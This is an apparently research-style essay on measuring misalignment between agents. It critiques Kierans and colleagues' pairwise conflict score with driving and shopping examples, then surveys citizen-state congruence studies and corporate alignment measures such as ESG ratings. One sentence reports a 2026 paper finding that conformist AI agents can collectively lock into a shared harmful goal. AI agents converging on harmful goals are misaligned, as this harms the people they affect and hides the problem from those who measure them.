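Even if the goals conflict completely in every area, the overall score for one car and one pedestrian is only 0.21, because the area that matters most to the pedestrian scores 0.70 but the other seven average 0.14. In a simulated population of 1,000, half cars and half pedestrians, only about half of all pairs contain one of each, so the score is about 0.11. With every weight set to 1, the population's score would be 0.50. Kierans and colleagues ran this comparison to confirm that the low weights caused the low score.

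This is a problem for comparing agents, because the list of areas is a matter of choice. Changing the list can change the score for one car and one pedestrian even if both stay the same. Adding eight more areas that the pedestrian does not care about would halve the score, from 0.21 to 0.11. Combining the red light, stop sign and emergency vehicle areas into a single traffic law area, with their average contribution, would raise it to 0.24.

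In a 2023 workshop paper, Kierans and colleagues warned that adding "trivially agreeable goals" could make agents look better aligned than they are. They suggested dividing the weighted conflict by the total weight, so that unimportant areas hardly count. If the car and the pedestrian conflicted completely over pedestrian collisions and agreed on everything else, the 2025 formula would give 0.09, whereas dividing by the sum of the geometric means would give 0.41. But two agents who barely care about anything can then score as high as two who care intensely. The 2025 paper rejects a different correction, which makes each agent's weights add up to 1, because scores then depended more on the number of areas than on the agents' priorities.

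Dividing by the total weight seems better for comparing agents across different lists of areas. Publishing the score for each area would be better still, so that readers can see which ones affect the average most.

### Which inputs were measured

The 2017 contention scores came from real polls and votes, but Kierans and colleagues chose almost all the inputs to their case studies. In the shopping example, they set every goal, weight and conflict value themselves. A reader who thinks the retailer and the customer conflict by 0.3 over household goods rather than 0.5 can recalculate the score, but has no data to show which value is right.

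In the driving example, Kierans and colleagues took the car's weights from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, which multiplies a car's driving score by 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and by 0.60 for hitting another vehicle. They subtracted each number from 1 to get the weight. These weights reflect how a competition ranks software, which may differ from what a particular car is built to do. They estimated the pedestrian's weights, and tried conflict values of 0.5 and 1 without evidence for either.

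CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* has since changed the rules. A larger coefficient now means a heavier penalty, the coefficient for hitting a pedestrian is 1.0, and the coefficients are used in a different formula. Subtracting the coefficient from 1 would now give pedestrian collisions a weight of 0. The misalignment score for one car and one pedestrian stays at 0.21 if we instead use the share of the driving score that a car loses on its first offence, and rises to 0.28 if we use the new coefficients directly as weights.

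For the same scenario, the earlier version of the paper treated the two agents' goals as identical, left out the conflict value, and used the ordinary average of their weights as the misalignment score. This gave 0.70 for pedestrian collisions. Under that method, the more strongly the car and the pedestrian both want to avoid a collision, the higher their misalignment score, even though the model's own definition gives identical goals a conflict value of 0. The 2025 version is more coherent because it assumes that the agents disagree about how to avoid the collision. But its score depends mostly on the size of that conflict, which is assumed even though it is the quantity most worth measuring.

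A case study in the earlier version also shows why stated goals may not be enough. An American and an Italian discuss gun control on a forum that a language model moderates. The two users disagree about guns, but both want to take part fully, and the moderator's goal is to block toxic or extreme opinions. These goals hardly conflict as stated. But if the model learned from mostly American text, it may treat an opinion that is ordinary in Italy as extreme and delete the Italian's posts. Comparing only the written goals would miss this conflict, which a researcher could find by looking at which posts the moderator deleted.

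### One firm against everyone else

The population score is least suitable for measuring how far a company conflicts with everyone else, which is what people most often ask about a company. Suppose a firm wants to build on a park, and all nine people who live nearby want to keep it. These ten agents form 45 pairs, nine of which conflict, so the population score is 0.2. If 99 people live nearby and all want to keep the park, 99 of 4,950 pairs conflict and the score falls to 0.02.

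| People who all oppose the firm | Conflicting pairs | All pairs | Population score | Agent-to-population score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 45 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 99 | 99 | 4,950 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 999 | 999 | 499,500 | 0.002 | 1 |

The score falls because most pairs consist of two residents, who agree with each other. It is a sensible measure of conflict across the whole neighbourhood. But anyone who read it as a measure of the firm's conduct would conclude that a firm becomes better aligned by antagonizing more people.

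The same thing happens in the shopping example. Kierans and colleagues say it is easy to add more agents of each kind and recalculate. With 1,000 identical customers instead of one, the score for household goods falls from 0.42 to 0.002, even though the app tempts every customer just as before.

An agent-to-population score avoids this by holding one agent fixed and drawing only the other member of the pair at random. For a firm and *N* people, it is

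agent-to-population score = (sum of *c* between the firm's goal and each person's goal) ÷ *N*

It is 1 in every row of the table, because any resident one draws opposes the firm. The two scores are connected. If *S* is the firm's agent-to-population score and *M* is the population score of the people without the firm, then the population score with the firm included is

(2/(*N* + 1)) × *S* + ((*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1)) × *M*

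With 99 people, the firm's own conflicts make up only 2% of the weight in this sum. In a country of millions, their share would be too small to notice.

How to interpret the agent-to-population score depends on how much the people disagree with each other. If residents split 60 to 40 over the park, a firm that sides with the majority scores 0.4, which is the best score a firm taking either side can get. In a neighbourhood that agrees, the same score would mean that the firm had a conflict it could have avoided. Researchers should therefore report the firm's score alongside the lowest score that any available goal would achieve.

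The population score is still the better choice when no single agent is being evaluated. A mediator might use it to find the problem areas that most divide a community, and a government could use it to check whether a compromise had reduced conflict among everyone affected.

### Goals that an agent does not have

Both scores keep the rule that an agent without a goal conflicts with nobody. This makes sense for a citizen who has never heard of an issue, but much less sense for a powerful agent that does damage through indifference. For example, a chemical company that dumps waste in a river may have no goal for the river, so under the rule it is perfectly aligned with the people who drink from it.

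The weights have a similar effect. If the company does have a goal for the river but gives it a weight of 0.01, and residents give theirs a weight of 1, the geometric mean is √0.01 = 0.1, so a complete conflict counts for a tenth of its full value. The company could lower its misalignment score by giving its goal less weight. The earlier version of the paper used the ordinary average, which would give 0.505.

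For an agent-to-population score, it seems better to use only the people's weights, since they bear the consequences. One could also define the company's goal by what its conduct brings about. Its goal would then be cheap waste disposal, which does conflict with clean water. The choice of how to describe the goal can therefore move the score from 0 to 1.

### The limits that the model's designers state

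Kierans and colleagues list several simplifying assumptions in an appendix. The model assumes that conflict is symmetric and that every agent is equally likely to be drawn. It describes a single moment and leaves out differences in power and any synergy between agents.

Conflict often runs in one direction. A factory's discharge may ruin a fishery, while the fishery does nothing to hinder the factory. A researcher who gives the pair a single conflict value has to choose the larger effect, the smaller one or something in between. With a separate value for each direction, an agent-to-population score can count only how far the factory's goal obstructs each person's.

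If every agent is equally likely to be drawn, a recommender that deals with millions of people counts no more than any one of them. An alternative is to draw pairs in proportion to how often they interact. Shoppers interact mostly with the recommender, not with one another, so nearly every pair drawn would include it. In the park example, if the only interactions were between the firm and each resident, this method would give a score of 1 whether there were nine residents or 999.

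A measurement at a single point in time can mislead because agents influence one another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that AI agents that tend to follow the majority can get stuck in a misaligned state. If all the agents in such a group came to share one harmful goal, their population score would be 0 and would hide the problem, unless the population also included the people they harm.

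This measure leaves out power, so a goal counts the same whether or not its holder can act on it. This matters most when comparing a company with a state.

The model also computes its score only from conflicts between pairs of agents, so it can miss conflicts that involve three or more. Suppose three villages each want a new school, and the budget covers two. Any two villages can both get one, so every conflict value is 0 and the score is 0, even though one village will go without. Shared budgets, fisheries and roads produce conflicts like this. One remedy is to add the budget's owner to the population as an agent with its own goal, although the conflict then appears to be between that agent and the villages rather than among the villages.

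Kierans and colleagues say that problem areas are easy to choose by intuition but hard to define rigorously. Areas overlap and affect one another. For example, rolling slowly through a stop sign is illegal but predictable, while speeding through it is illegal and dangerous. If "obeying the law" and "avoiding collisions" are separate areas, speeding through the sign is counted twice. Researchers could make the measure harder to manipulate by fixing the list of areas before they look at any agent's goals.

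### What it would take to include companies and states

Kierans and colleagues leave corporations and nation-states to future work, although the retailer in their shopping example is already a company. Their formula needs no change because it accepts any agent with a goal, but supplying the inputs is difficult.

The first input is the collective agent's goal in each problem area. The model allows only one goal per area, while a company may have several departments with different goals. If an analyst judges from a company's conduct that there is a 70% chance it is pursuing growth and a 30% chance it is pursuing short-term profit, the analyst can calculate the score for each goal and take the weighted average. If people conflict with the first goal by 0.2 on average and with the second by 0.8, the result is 0.38. The analyst would be wise to report the range too, because the company may be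 pursuing only one of these goals, in which case the correct score is 0.2 or 0.8 rather than 0.38.

The second rule concerns the members of a collective agent. A company's employees have their own goals and may also be its customers or neighbours. They belong in the reference population as individuals if the company affects them, but a researcher should not also assign each of them the company's goal. Doing so would count that goal thousands of times and could make it look popular. The same applies to a state's officials, who are also citizens.

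Third, someone has to measure the conflict values. For an agent-to-population score, a survey could describe what a company does in one area and ask people how far it obstructs what they want. Suppose that, of 1,000 randomly chosen residents, 620 say it obstructs them completely, 200 say partly and 180 say not at all. If "partly" counts as 0.5, the score is 0.72, with a margin of sampling error of about 0.02. Counting "partly" as 0.25 would lower the score to 0.67, so the value chosen for "partly" affects the score more than sampling error does. A population score would also require conflict values between the residents' goals, which are harder to ask about because most people have never considered whether their wishes are compatible with a stranger's.

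Survey answers also depend on what people know. Residents who have never heard of a company's waste pipe will report no conflict over it. Researchers could describe the pipe before asking, but their wording may influence the answers. They could instead compare the company's conduct with goals that residents had already stated, such as having safe drinking water. This method is less open to leading questions, but researchers must then judge how far the pipe conflicts with that goal, which requires measurements of the water as well as opinions.

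## Measuring states against their citizens

Researchers have already gathered much of the data needed to score the misalignment of one kind of collective agent, the state. Political scientists have compared the positions of politicians and citizens since the 1960s, and they call the closeness of the match congruence. In a typical study, voters and members of parliament place themselves on the same left-right scale, and the researchers measure how far apart the two groups are.

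### One government or many representatives

*Electoral Systems and Citizen-Elite Ideological Congruence* (Golder and Ferland) describes representation as a series of stages in which citizens' preferences become votes, votes become seats, seats become governments, and governments' proposals become policies. Researchers can compare citizens with the result of any stage, and *Measuring representation* (Louwerse and Andeweg, 2020) notes that gaps generally become more likely at later stages.

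Golder and Stramski (2010), in *Ideological Congruence and Electoral Institutions*, distinguished two kinds of comparison. Many-to-one congruence compares all citizens with a single position, usually the government's, which they calculate as the average of the governing parties' positions, weighted by seats. Many-to-many congruence compares the distribution of citizens' positions with that of legislators' positions.

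Suppose 40% of citizens are at 1 on a five-point scale, 20% are at 3 and 40% are at 5, and the government is at 3. The government matches the median citizen, but its average distance from citizens is 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. No other position would give a lower average, so the 1.6 comes entirely from disagreement among citizens. A legislature has many members, so it could match these citizens perfectly, with 40% of its members at 1, 20% at 3 and 40% at 5.

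Louwerse and Andeweg connect the choice of comparison to different ideals of democracy. People who think policy should be what the majority would choose will care most about the government's distance from the median citizen. Those who think democracy should protect minorities by including them in decisions will want parliament to reflect the full range of opinion. Louwerse and Andeweg acknowledge that even a parliament that does this must eventually reach one decision, and nothing guarantees that the minority will like it.

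Similar averages can mislead here too, as an example from Louwerse and Andeweg shows. In 1971, Dutch voters for three religious parties had an average position of 3.76 on a seven-point abortion scale, and the parties' deputies averaged 3.57. Yet almost 45% of the voters were at 1 or 7, while none of the deputies were.

Golder and Stramski used both comparisons on 41 elections in 24 democracies. They asked whether congruence is higher under proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes, than under majoritarian systems, where the leading candidate in each district typically takes the seat. Legislatures were substantially closer to citizens under proportional representation, but governments were not. This makes sense, because small parties that win seats still have to negotiate a place in a governing coalition. Earlier studies had found that governments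 were also more congruent under proportional systems. Powell, a leading proponent of that view, later wrote that the pattern had "ceased to hold" and that it depends on how polarized the parties are.

Some of this disagreement may come from the data. Golder and Stramski estimated parties' positions from citizens' perceptions, while Powell's earlier work used experts' ratings. Other researchers infer voters' positions from the parties they vote for, which tends to overestimate congruence because it assumes that everyone votes for the closest party.

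### The earth mover's distance

*A New Measure of Congruence* (Lupu, Selios and Warner, 2017) compares whole distributions using the earth mover's distance, a measure borrowed from computer science. If each distribution is a row of piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one row into the other, where work is the share of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels.

If the same citizens have a legislature with 20% of its members at 1, 60% at 3 and 20% at 5, we can turn the citizens' distribution into the legislature's by moving 20% of the total from 1 to 3 and another 20% from 5 to 3. Each move covers two points, so the distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, even though the average position is 3 in both groups.

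On a single scale, we can find the share of each group at or below each point and add up the gaps between the shares. NPTEL's lecture notes *Earth Mover's Distance (EMD)* call this shortcut the match distance.

| Share at or below this point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Legislators | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

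The differences again sum to 0.8. Golder and Stramski's many-to-many measure adds up differences in the same way, so it gives the same answer here. The results can differ when positions fall between the points of the scale. Lupu and colleagues object that the older measures sort positions into bins, which requires an arbitrary choice of bins and discards the differences within each one. The older measures also compare people on one dimension at a time, whereas the earth mover's distance can compare them on several together, such as taxation and immigration.

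Another older measure adds up the overlap between the two distributions. If every citizen is at 1, the overlap is zero whether every legislator is at 2 or at 5. The earth mover's distance is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, which describes the gap better.

Lupu and colleagues used the new measure to revisit two debates and report that it had important implications for the conclusions of both. The first was about why congruence differs among Latin American countries. The second was about whether proportional systems have more congruent legislatures. Louwerse and Andeweg cite the paper as evidence against Golder and Stramski's finding that they do, but still conclude that proportional systems do somewhat better at this stage, "if anything". A finding that depends this much on how researchers measure distance seems a weak basis for recommending an electoral system.

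### Which citizens legislators resemble

A legislature can be fairly close to citizens as a whole but much closer to some of them than to others. Lupu and Warner, in *Affluence and Congruence* (2022), gathered every publicly available survey of national legislators that asked about left and right, and matched each one with surveys of citizens from the same legislative term. The surveys provided 92,000 observations of legislators and 3.9 million of citizens from 52 countries, mostly in Europe and Latin America. They converted all the answers to a scale from −1 to 1 and divided each country's citizens in each year into fifths by affluence, using possessions such as cars and refrigerators where they could, and income or occupation elsewhere.

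The study measured congruence in two ways. The first paired citizens with legislators from the same country and year, producing 99 million pairs, and estimated how the distance within a pair varied with the citizen's affluence. The second calculated the earth mover's distance between the legislators and each fifth of the citizens.

Both methods showed a bias towards the affluent. The average earth mover's distance from legislators was 0.18 for the richest fifth and about 0.03, or 16%, more for less affluent citizens. On a scale from 0 to 10, these distances are about 0.9 and 1.05 points. In the quarter of cases where rich and poor disagreed most, legislators were 31% further from the poor than from the rich. Lupu and Warner found no clear difference between the richest fifth and the middle fifth.

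The two methods reward different legislatures, as we can see by giving the citizens in the five-point example four possible parliaments.

| Legislators | Earth mover's distance | Average distance between a citizen and a legislator |
|---|---|---|
| 40% at 1, 20% at 3, 40% at 5 | 0 | 1.92 |
| 20% at 1, 60% at 3, 20% at 5 | 0.8 | 1.76 |
| All at 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| All at 5 | 2 | 2 |

The parliament that mirrors the citizens perfectly is the best of the four by the earth mover's distance. It is nearly the worst by the average of the pairs, because each camp is far from the other camp's representatives. Averaging the pairs favours a parliament of centrists, although Lupu and Warner argue that a legislature in which everyone agrees with the median voter is not ideal. Averaging can also make a group with many members at the extremes look badly represented even if it has its fair share of seats.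 The bias does not depend on the method, since Lupu and Warner found a gap of 12% even when they compared only the average positions of poor citizens, rich citizens and legislators.

More importantly, the bias reverses on some issues. In Latin America, where Lupu and Warner had more detailed surveys, legislators were about 7% closer to the richest fifth than to the poorest on the state's role in the economy, but 37% closer to the poorest on same-sex marriage. The pattern was broadly similar in data from Sweden and 17 African countries, where the affluent were better represented on economic issues and the poor on cultural ones.

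Legislators may be closer to the poor on marriage for reasons other than listening to them. In most of the Latin American countries, legislators wanted even less state intervention in the economy than the richest fifth did, and they were also fairly conservative about marriage. Lupu and Warner consider one possible explanation, that business groups and churches pull legislators to the right on both issues, which brings them closer to the rich on the economy and to the poor on marriage. Whatever the reason, a single left-right score would combine two gaps that run in opposite directions.

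Voters and politicians may also mean different things by "left" and "right". *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation* (Saiegh, 2015) argues that the apparent gap between Latin American voters and politicians is mainly measurement error, and places both groups on a common scale to correct for it. Lupu and Warner lacked the survey questions needed for this correction, though their results also held among citizens who knew a lot about politics. *The Paradox of Representation* (Bauriegel, Jensen and Weisstanner, 2025), a conference paper, uses conceptual and theoretical arguments to challenge the conventional view that congruence favours wealthy and educated voters.

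Referendums avoid the problem of scales because legislators and citizens vote on the same text. Matsusaka (2026) collected 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 laws in ten US states and counted each vote as congruent if it matched the majority vote in the legislator's district. This measures congruence about as directly as possible, but only for the few laws that go to a referendum.

### From attitudes to policy

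Legislators can share citizens' opinions and still pass laws that citizens dislike, for instance under pressure from lobbyists, so researchers have to look at policy to find out what a state does. The best-known attempt concerns the United States, which is missing from Lupu and Warner's data because there has been no publicly available survey of members of Congress since a study published in 1963.

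Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that national surveys had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with a median income and among people at the 90th percentile, whose households received about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against each proposal, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

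The coefficients below show how strongly each group's preferences predicted adoption, first on their own and then with the other two groups held constant.

| Whose preferences | On their own | With the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences predicted policy fairly well on their own, but the effect almost vanished once Gilens and Page took the other groups into account. A policy's chance of adoption was about 30% whether few or many average citizens favoured it, but rose from about 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%. Business groups, whose positions tended slightly to oppose average citizens' preferences, had nearly twice the estimated effect of mass-membership groups.

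Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the two groups almost always agree and that the rich win only slightly more often when the groups disagree. Gilens and Page's own data also show broad agreement, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two groups' preferences, so their estimates of who has influence rest heavily on the cases in which the groups differ. All three sets of preferences in their model together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so most of what determined whether a policy passed was outside the model.

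Gilens and Page accept that average citizens often get what they want, but call this "democracy by coincidence". They add that the disagreements include important subjects such as taxation, trade and company regulation. They think they probably underestimated the influence of the truly wealthy, because someone at the 90th percentile is comfortable rather than rich.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. *Measuring Political Inequality* (Bartels, 2023) distinguishes unequal congruence from unequal influence. Suppose average and affluent citizens agree on 90 of 100 proposals, and the state always does what the affluent want. Average citizens have no influence, but they get their way 90% of the time. This state's misalignment score would be 0.1, which is low and correct. But we could learn little from that score about what would happen if the two groups' interests began to diverge.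 For that, we would need to know who has the influence.

A state can also respond to public opinion and still go against what most people want. Suppose 55%, 65% and 75% of people in three districts support a law, but only the third district's representative votes for it. The representatives would count as responsive in a statistical model, because votes for the law rise with support for it, but two of the three voted against their district's majority. If all three had voted for the law, the model would show no responsiveness, even though every majority got what it wanted. Coefficients like those in the table are therefore a poor substitute for counting how often the state does what people want.

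Gilens and Page also found that when at least 80% of the public wanted a change, they got it only about 43% of the time, which may be the most useful result for measuring misalignment. Even changes that both the affluent and interest groups strongly supported passed only about 56% of the time. Gilens and Page attribute this to a system designed with many opportunities to block a proposal. Much of the gap between the American state and its citizens may therefore come from its procedures rather than from any group's preferences, just as a board's voting rule can lead to a decision that its directors oppose. People who want to keep things as they are benefit from these procedures and usually get their way.

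Evidence from other countries points to a smaller advantage for the rich. *Rich Have a Slight Edge* covers about 3,000 policy proposals in thirty countries over almost forty years, and its main finding is the one in its title. This is a good reason not to treat Gilens and Page's result as a description of democracies in general, but it does not settle the American dispute, because the advantage could be slight on average and still large in a particular country.

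### People and opinions that congruence leaves out

Studies of congruence compare a state with its own citizens, so they miss the harm it does to foreigners. Suppose a country of 10 million people plans to dam a river, and 80% of them approve. Five million people in a country downstream depend on the river, and all of them oppose the dam. The state has an agent-to-population score of 0.2 when measured against its citizens alone. If we include the people downstream, 7 million out of 15 million are opposed and the score rises to 0.47.

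Both numbers are valid because they measure different things. A state has special duties to its citizens, who elect it and pay for it, and few people think it should give everyone on Earth an equal say in its school curriculum. But for decisions about rivers, emissions or war, a reference population limited to citizens leaves out many of the people with the most to lose. Researchers could choose the population for each problem area based on whom the decisions affect, and report the results for citizens and foreigners side by side.

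In authoritarian states, it is hard to find out even what the citizens want. People who fear punishment may tell an interviewer that they agree with the government, which makes the state look well aligned. A state that frightens its citizens more could therefore score better. Legislators there have similar reasons to hide their opinions.

One partial remedy is a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Researchers give half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60% of people support the president. The method needs a large sample and a government that allows the survey. It also cannot help if people have never been able to hear the arguments against the president.

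That last problem exists in democracies too. Gilens and Page mention that elites can shape what the public wants, sometimes called the "third face" of power, and note that successful persuasion might help explain why affluent and average Americans agree so often. Suppose a government is at 4 on the five-point scale and its citizens are all at 2. After ten years of one-sided broadcasts, the citizens have moved to 4. The distance has fallen from 2 to 0, although the government has not changed.

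Measuring congruence repeatedly would show whether the government's policies or citizens' preferences had changed. It would not show whether the government had persuaded citizens legitimately, because using good evidence to convince people to wear seat belts would produce the same pattern as propaganda. Researchers would need to know how the government changed people's minds, for example whether it let opponents reply and whether its claims were true. They could also ask about things that propaganda is less likely to change, such as whether people have enough to eat, and compare the answers with what the state does.

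## Measuring corporations

The natural reference population for a state is its own citizens, though it should sometimes include foreigners too. The choice is less obvious for a company. Researchers have compared companies with their own published values, their employees, their shareholders and the wider public, and the same company can look well aligned with one of these and badly misaligned with another. A cigarette maker might live up to its stated commitment to teamwork, employ people who like working there and pay its shareholders well, while its product kills many of its customers.

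### Published values and employees' reviews

*When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (Sull, Turconi and Sull, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2020) compared the official values of more than 500 large organizations with 1.2 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. It gave each company two numbers for each of nine common values, including integrity and collaboration.

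One number was the emphasis a company put on the value, which Sull and colleagues calculated as 1 divided by the number of values the company listed, or 0 if it left that value out. Innovation got 25% at the broker Charles Schwab, which listed it among four values, and 5% at Quicken Loans, which listed it among 19. The other number came from the employee reviews. If half the employees who discussed integrity at a company did so positively, the company scored 50% for integrity. Sull and colleagues then ranked companies within their industries on each number and checked whether the two rankings matched.

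All nine correlations between the values companies emphasized and their staff's views of how well they lived up to them were very weak, and those for collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity were negative. Knowing that a company emphasizes integrity therefore barely helps predict whether its staff think it acts with integrity. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Barclays all listed ethics or integrity among their values in the years before their scandals came to light.

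This is good evidence against using mission statements to infer a company's goals, but it doesn't measure how far any company falls short of its own statement. If 90% of reviewers praised integrity at every company, the correlation would be zero even though no company fell short. Companies may also stress a value because they know they are weak on it. Deutsche Bank, for example, told employees that living by its values would help restore the trust it lost in the financial crisis. Employees can also only review what they see, and a Volkswagen assembly line worker could hardly have known about the software that cheated emissions tests.

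### Employees' own values

Employees can think a company lives up to its values without sharing those values. Organizational psychologists call the match between a person's values and a company's "person-organization fit". In the method that O'Reilly, Chatman and Caldwell introduced in 1991, a person sorts 54 short descriptions of a workplace into nine groups, from most to least desirable. People who know the company well sort the same descriptions by how accurate they are for that company, and researchers average these rankings to get the company's profile. Fit is the correlation between the person's ranking and the company's profile.

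A version with five values and two employees shows how this works.

| Value | Company's rank | Maya's rank | Tom's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Teamwork | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Innovation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fairness | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Stability | 5 | 5 | 4 |

With five ranks, the correlation is 1 minus a twentieth of the sum of the squared differences. Maya's squared differences from the company sum to 1 + 1 = 2, so her fit is 0.9. Tom's sum to 16 + 9 + 1 = 26, so his fit is −0.3. The average fit is 0.3.

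Later reviews of this research linked better fit to higher job satisfaction and commitment, and to fewer resignations. So the measure predicts things that matter to employees, which most misalignment scores have not been shown to do. But resignations also distort the measure, because employees who fit poorly are more likely to leave. If Tom leaves, average fit rises from 0.3 to 0.9, although only the staff has changed. A company that drives out everyone who objects to its conduct will therefore get a very high score. Researchers could reduce this problem by including people who recently left.

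### What shareholders want

The economist Milton Friedman argued that a company should serve its owners. In a 1962 passage that Elrick and Thies quote, he wrote that business has "one and only one social responsibility", which is to increase its profits within the rules of the game, without deception or fraud. In a 1970 article, he described executives as employees of the shareholders, who must run the business as the shareholders wish. He added that this will "generally" mean making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom.

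The word "generally" makes profit a prediction about what shareholders want. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept that many companies should serve their shareholders but dispute this prediction. Shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. If they would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage, they may want their company to do the same.

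Friedman's supporters reply that the company should make the money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when the company has no advantage over its shareholders, as with gifts to charity. But a company can often avoid a harm more cheaply than anyone can repair it. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Walmart may do more to prevent such killings by not selling the magazines than a concerned shareholder could by spending Walmart's dividends on gun control.

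They illustrate the general case with a company that can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. If repairing the damage costs $60, the extra $50 of profit will not pay for it. Let *λ* be the weight that a shareholder gives to the damage, from 0 for someone who cares only about money to 1 for someone who counts it in full. The shareholder votes for the clean option if

100 > 150 − 60*λ*

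which means that *λ* must be above 5/6. At *λ* = 0.9, the dirty option is worth 150 − 54 = 96, so clean wins. At *λ* = 0.5, it is worth 120, so dirty wins. The company's market value is higher with the dirty option in both cases. A misalignment score that used market value to stand for shareholders' wishes would be wrong about the first shareholder and right about the second.

Share trading doesn't reveal these wishes either. Hart and Zingales assume that people give weight to harm only when they feel responsible for it, so someone who would vote for the clean option may still pay full price for shares in a dirty company. This can lead to what they call "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers $110 for the clean company, planning to make it dirty, and says that anyone who refuses will later have to sell for less. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will almost certainly not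 affect the outcome, so they sell, even if most of them would have voted against the plan. Nobody profits from buying the dirty company to make it clean, because they would pay $150 for a company that will then earn $100. American courts and takeover defences have made bids like the first much harder, but Hart and Zingales think that directors who believe they must maximize share value can cause the same drift.

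Researchers who want to know what shareholders value therefore need votes or surveys. Ericson's *What Do Shareholders Want?* asked an approximately representative sample of Americans how they would vote on resolutions telling companies how to trade profits against benefits to customers. Only 7% voted for pure profit maximization. The median respondent valued $1 of consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, at $0.44 of profit. Among stockholders, the median was $0.27.

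Ericson's model converts these answers into prices. Markup should make up a share (1 − *v*)/*e* of the price, where *v* is the value of a dollar of consumer surplus and *e* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose *e* is 4 and the product costs $6 to make.

| Whose preferences | *v* | Best price |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants only profit | 0 | $8.00 |
| Median stock owner | 0.27 | $7.34 |
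| Median respondent | 0.44 | $6.98 |

A company that charges $8.00 is 66 cents away from the price the median stock owner wants and $1.02 away from the price the median respondent wants. These gaps are an unusually concrete measure of misalignment, but they rest on hypothetical votes, and people may be more generous in a survey than when their own dividends are at risk.

It also gives each stock owner one vote, whereas companies give one vote per share. According to Ericson, the top tenth of Americans by income own about 71% of stock but account for only about 22% of consumption, so high prices cost them less as customers than they gain as owners. *Voting on Public Goods* (Döttling, Levit and colleagues, 2026) models the general problem. When government works badly, socially minded companies can make up for some of its failures, but shareholder votes can still hurt citizens because they favour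 the preferences of the wealthy. A company could therefore follow its shareholders' wishes perfectly and still represent the public poorly.

### ESG ratings and why they disagree

ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings are the most widely used scores for companies' effects on the world. Rating agencies combine data on matters such as emissions, labour practices and boards of directors into one number. By 2020, investors with over $100 trillion in assets had signed a commitment to take such information into account.

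Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the environmental, social and governance ratings that six prominent agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Agreement was highest on the environment (0.53), lower on social matters (0.42) and lowest on governance (0.30). A company in one agency's top 10% could be below average according to another, so investors often couldn't tell leading companies from ordinary ones.

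Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources. To illustrate them, suppose two raters score companies on a scale where 0 is average and higher scores are better.

| | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Labour practices | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lobbying | Not covered | None | −1 | 0.2 |
| Overall rating | 1.0 | | 0.2 | |

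The gap of 0.8 between the two ratings has these parts:

- **Measurement (0.5):** the raters use different indicators for the same thing. Rater A judges labour practices by staff turnover, which is low, and rater B by the number of labour lawsuits, which is average. If both gave labour practices a weight of 0.5, halfway between their actual weights, this difference would move the ratings 0.5 apart.
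- **Scope (0.2):** the raters cover different things. Only rater B considers lobbying, which lowers its rating by 0.2.
- **Weight (0.1):** the raters disagree about how much each thing matters. Rater A gives more weight to labour practices, where it thinks the company does well, and this accounts for the rest of the gap.

To do this with real ratings, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the weight each agency gave each category. Across all pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%.

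The sources of divergence varied between pairs of agencies. KLD and MSCI had the same owner and probably used similar data, and 81% of their divergence came from scope. For Moody's and Refinitiv, 79% came from measurement. Some measurement gaps are hard to excuse. Whether one person is both chief executive and chair is a matter of public record, yet agencies' scores on it correlated at only 0.59. Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores on lobbying were negatively correlated.

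Weights were not the main reason the ratings differed, even though the agencies' weights differed greatly. KLD and Moody's, for example, shared none of their three most important categories. Changing the weights hardly affects a company's rating if an agency tends to give it similar scores in every category. Agreeing on which values matter, and therefore on weights, would do little to bring the ratings together while the agencies disagree about what companies have done.

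The split depends on the method. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, all the divergence would have counted as scope, because no two agencies' indicators were exactly the same. When they used a regression, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight contributed little either way. Measurement was again the main source in data from 2017.

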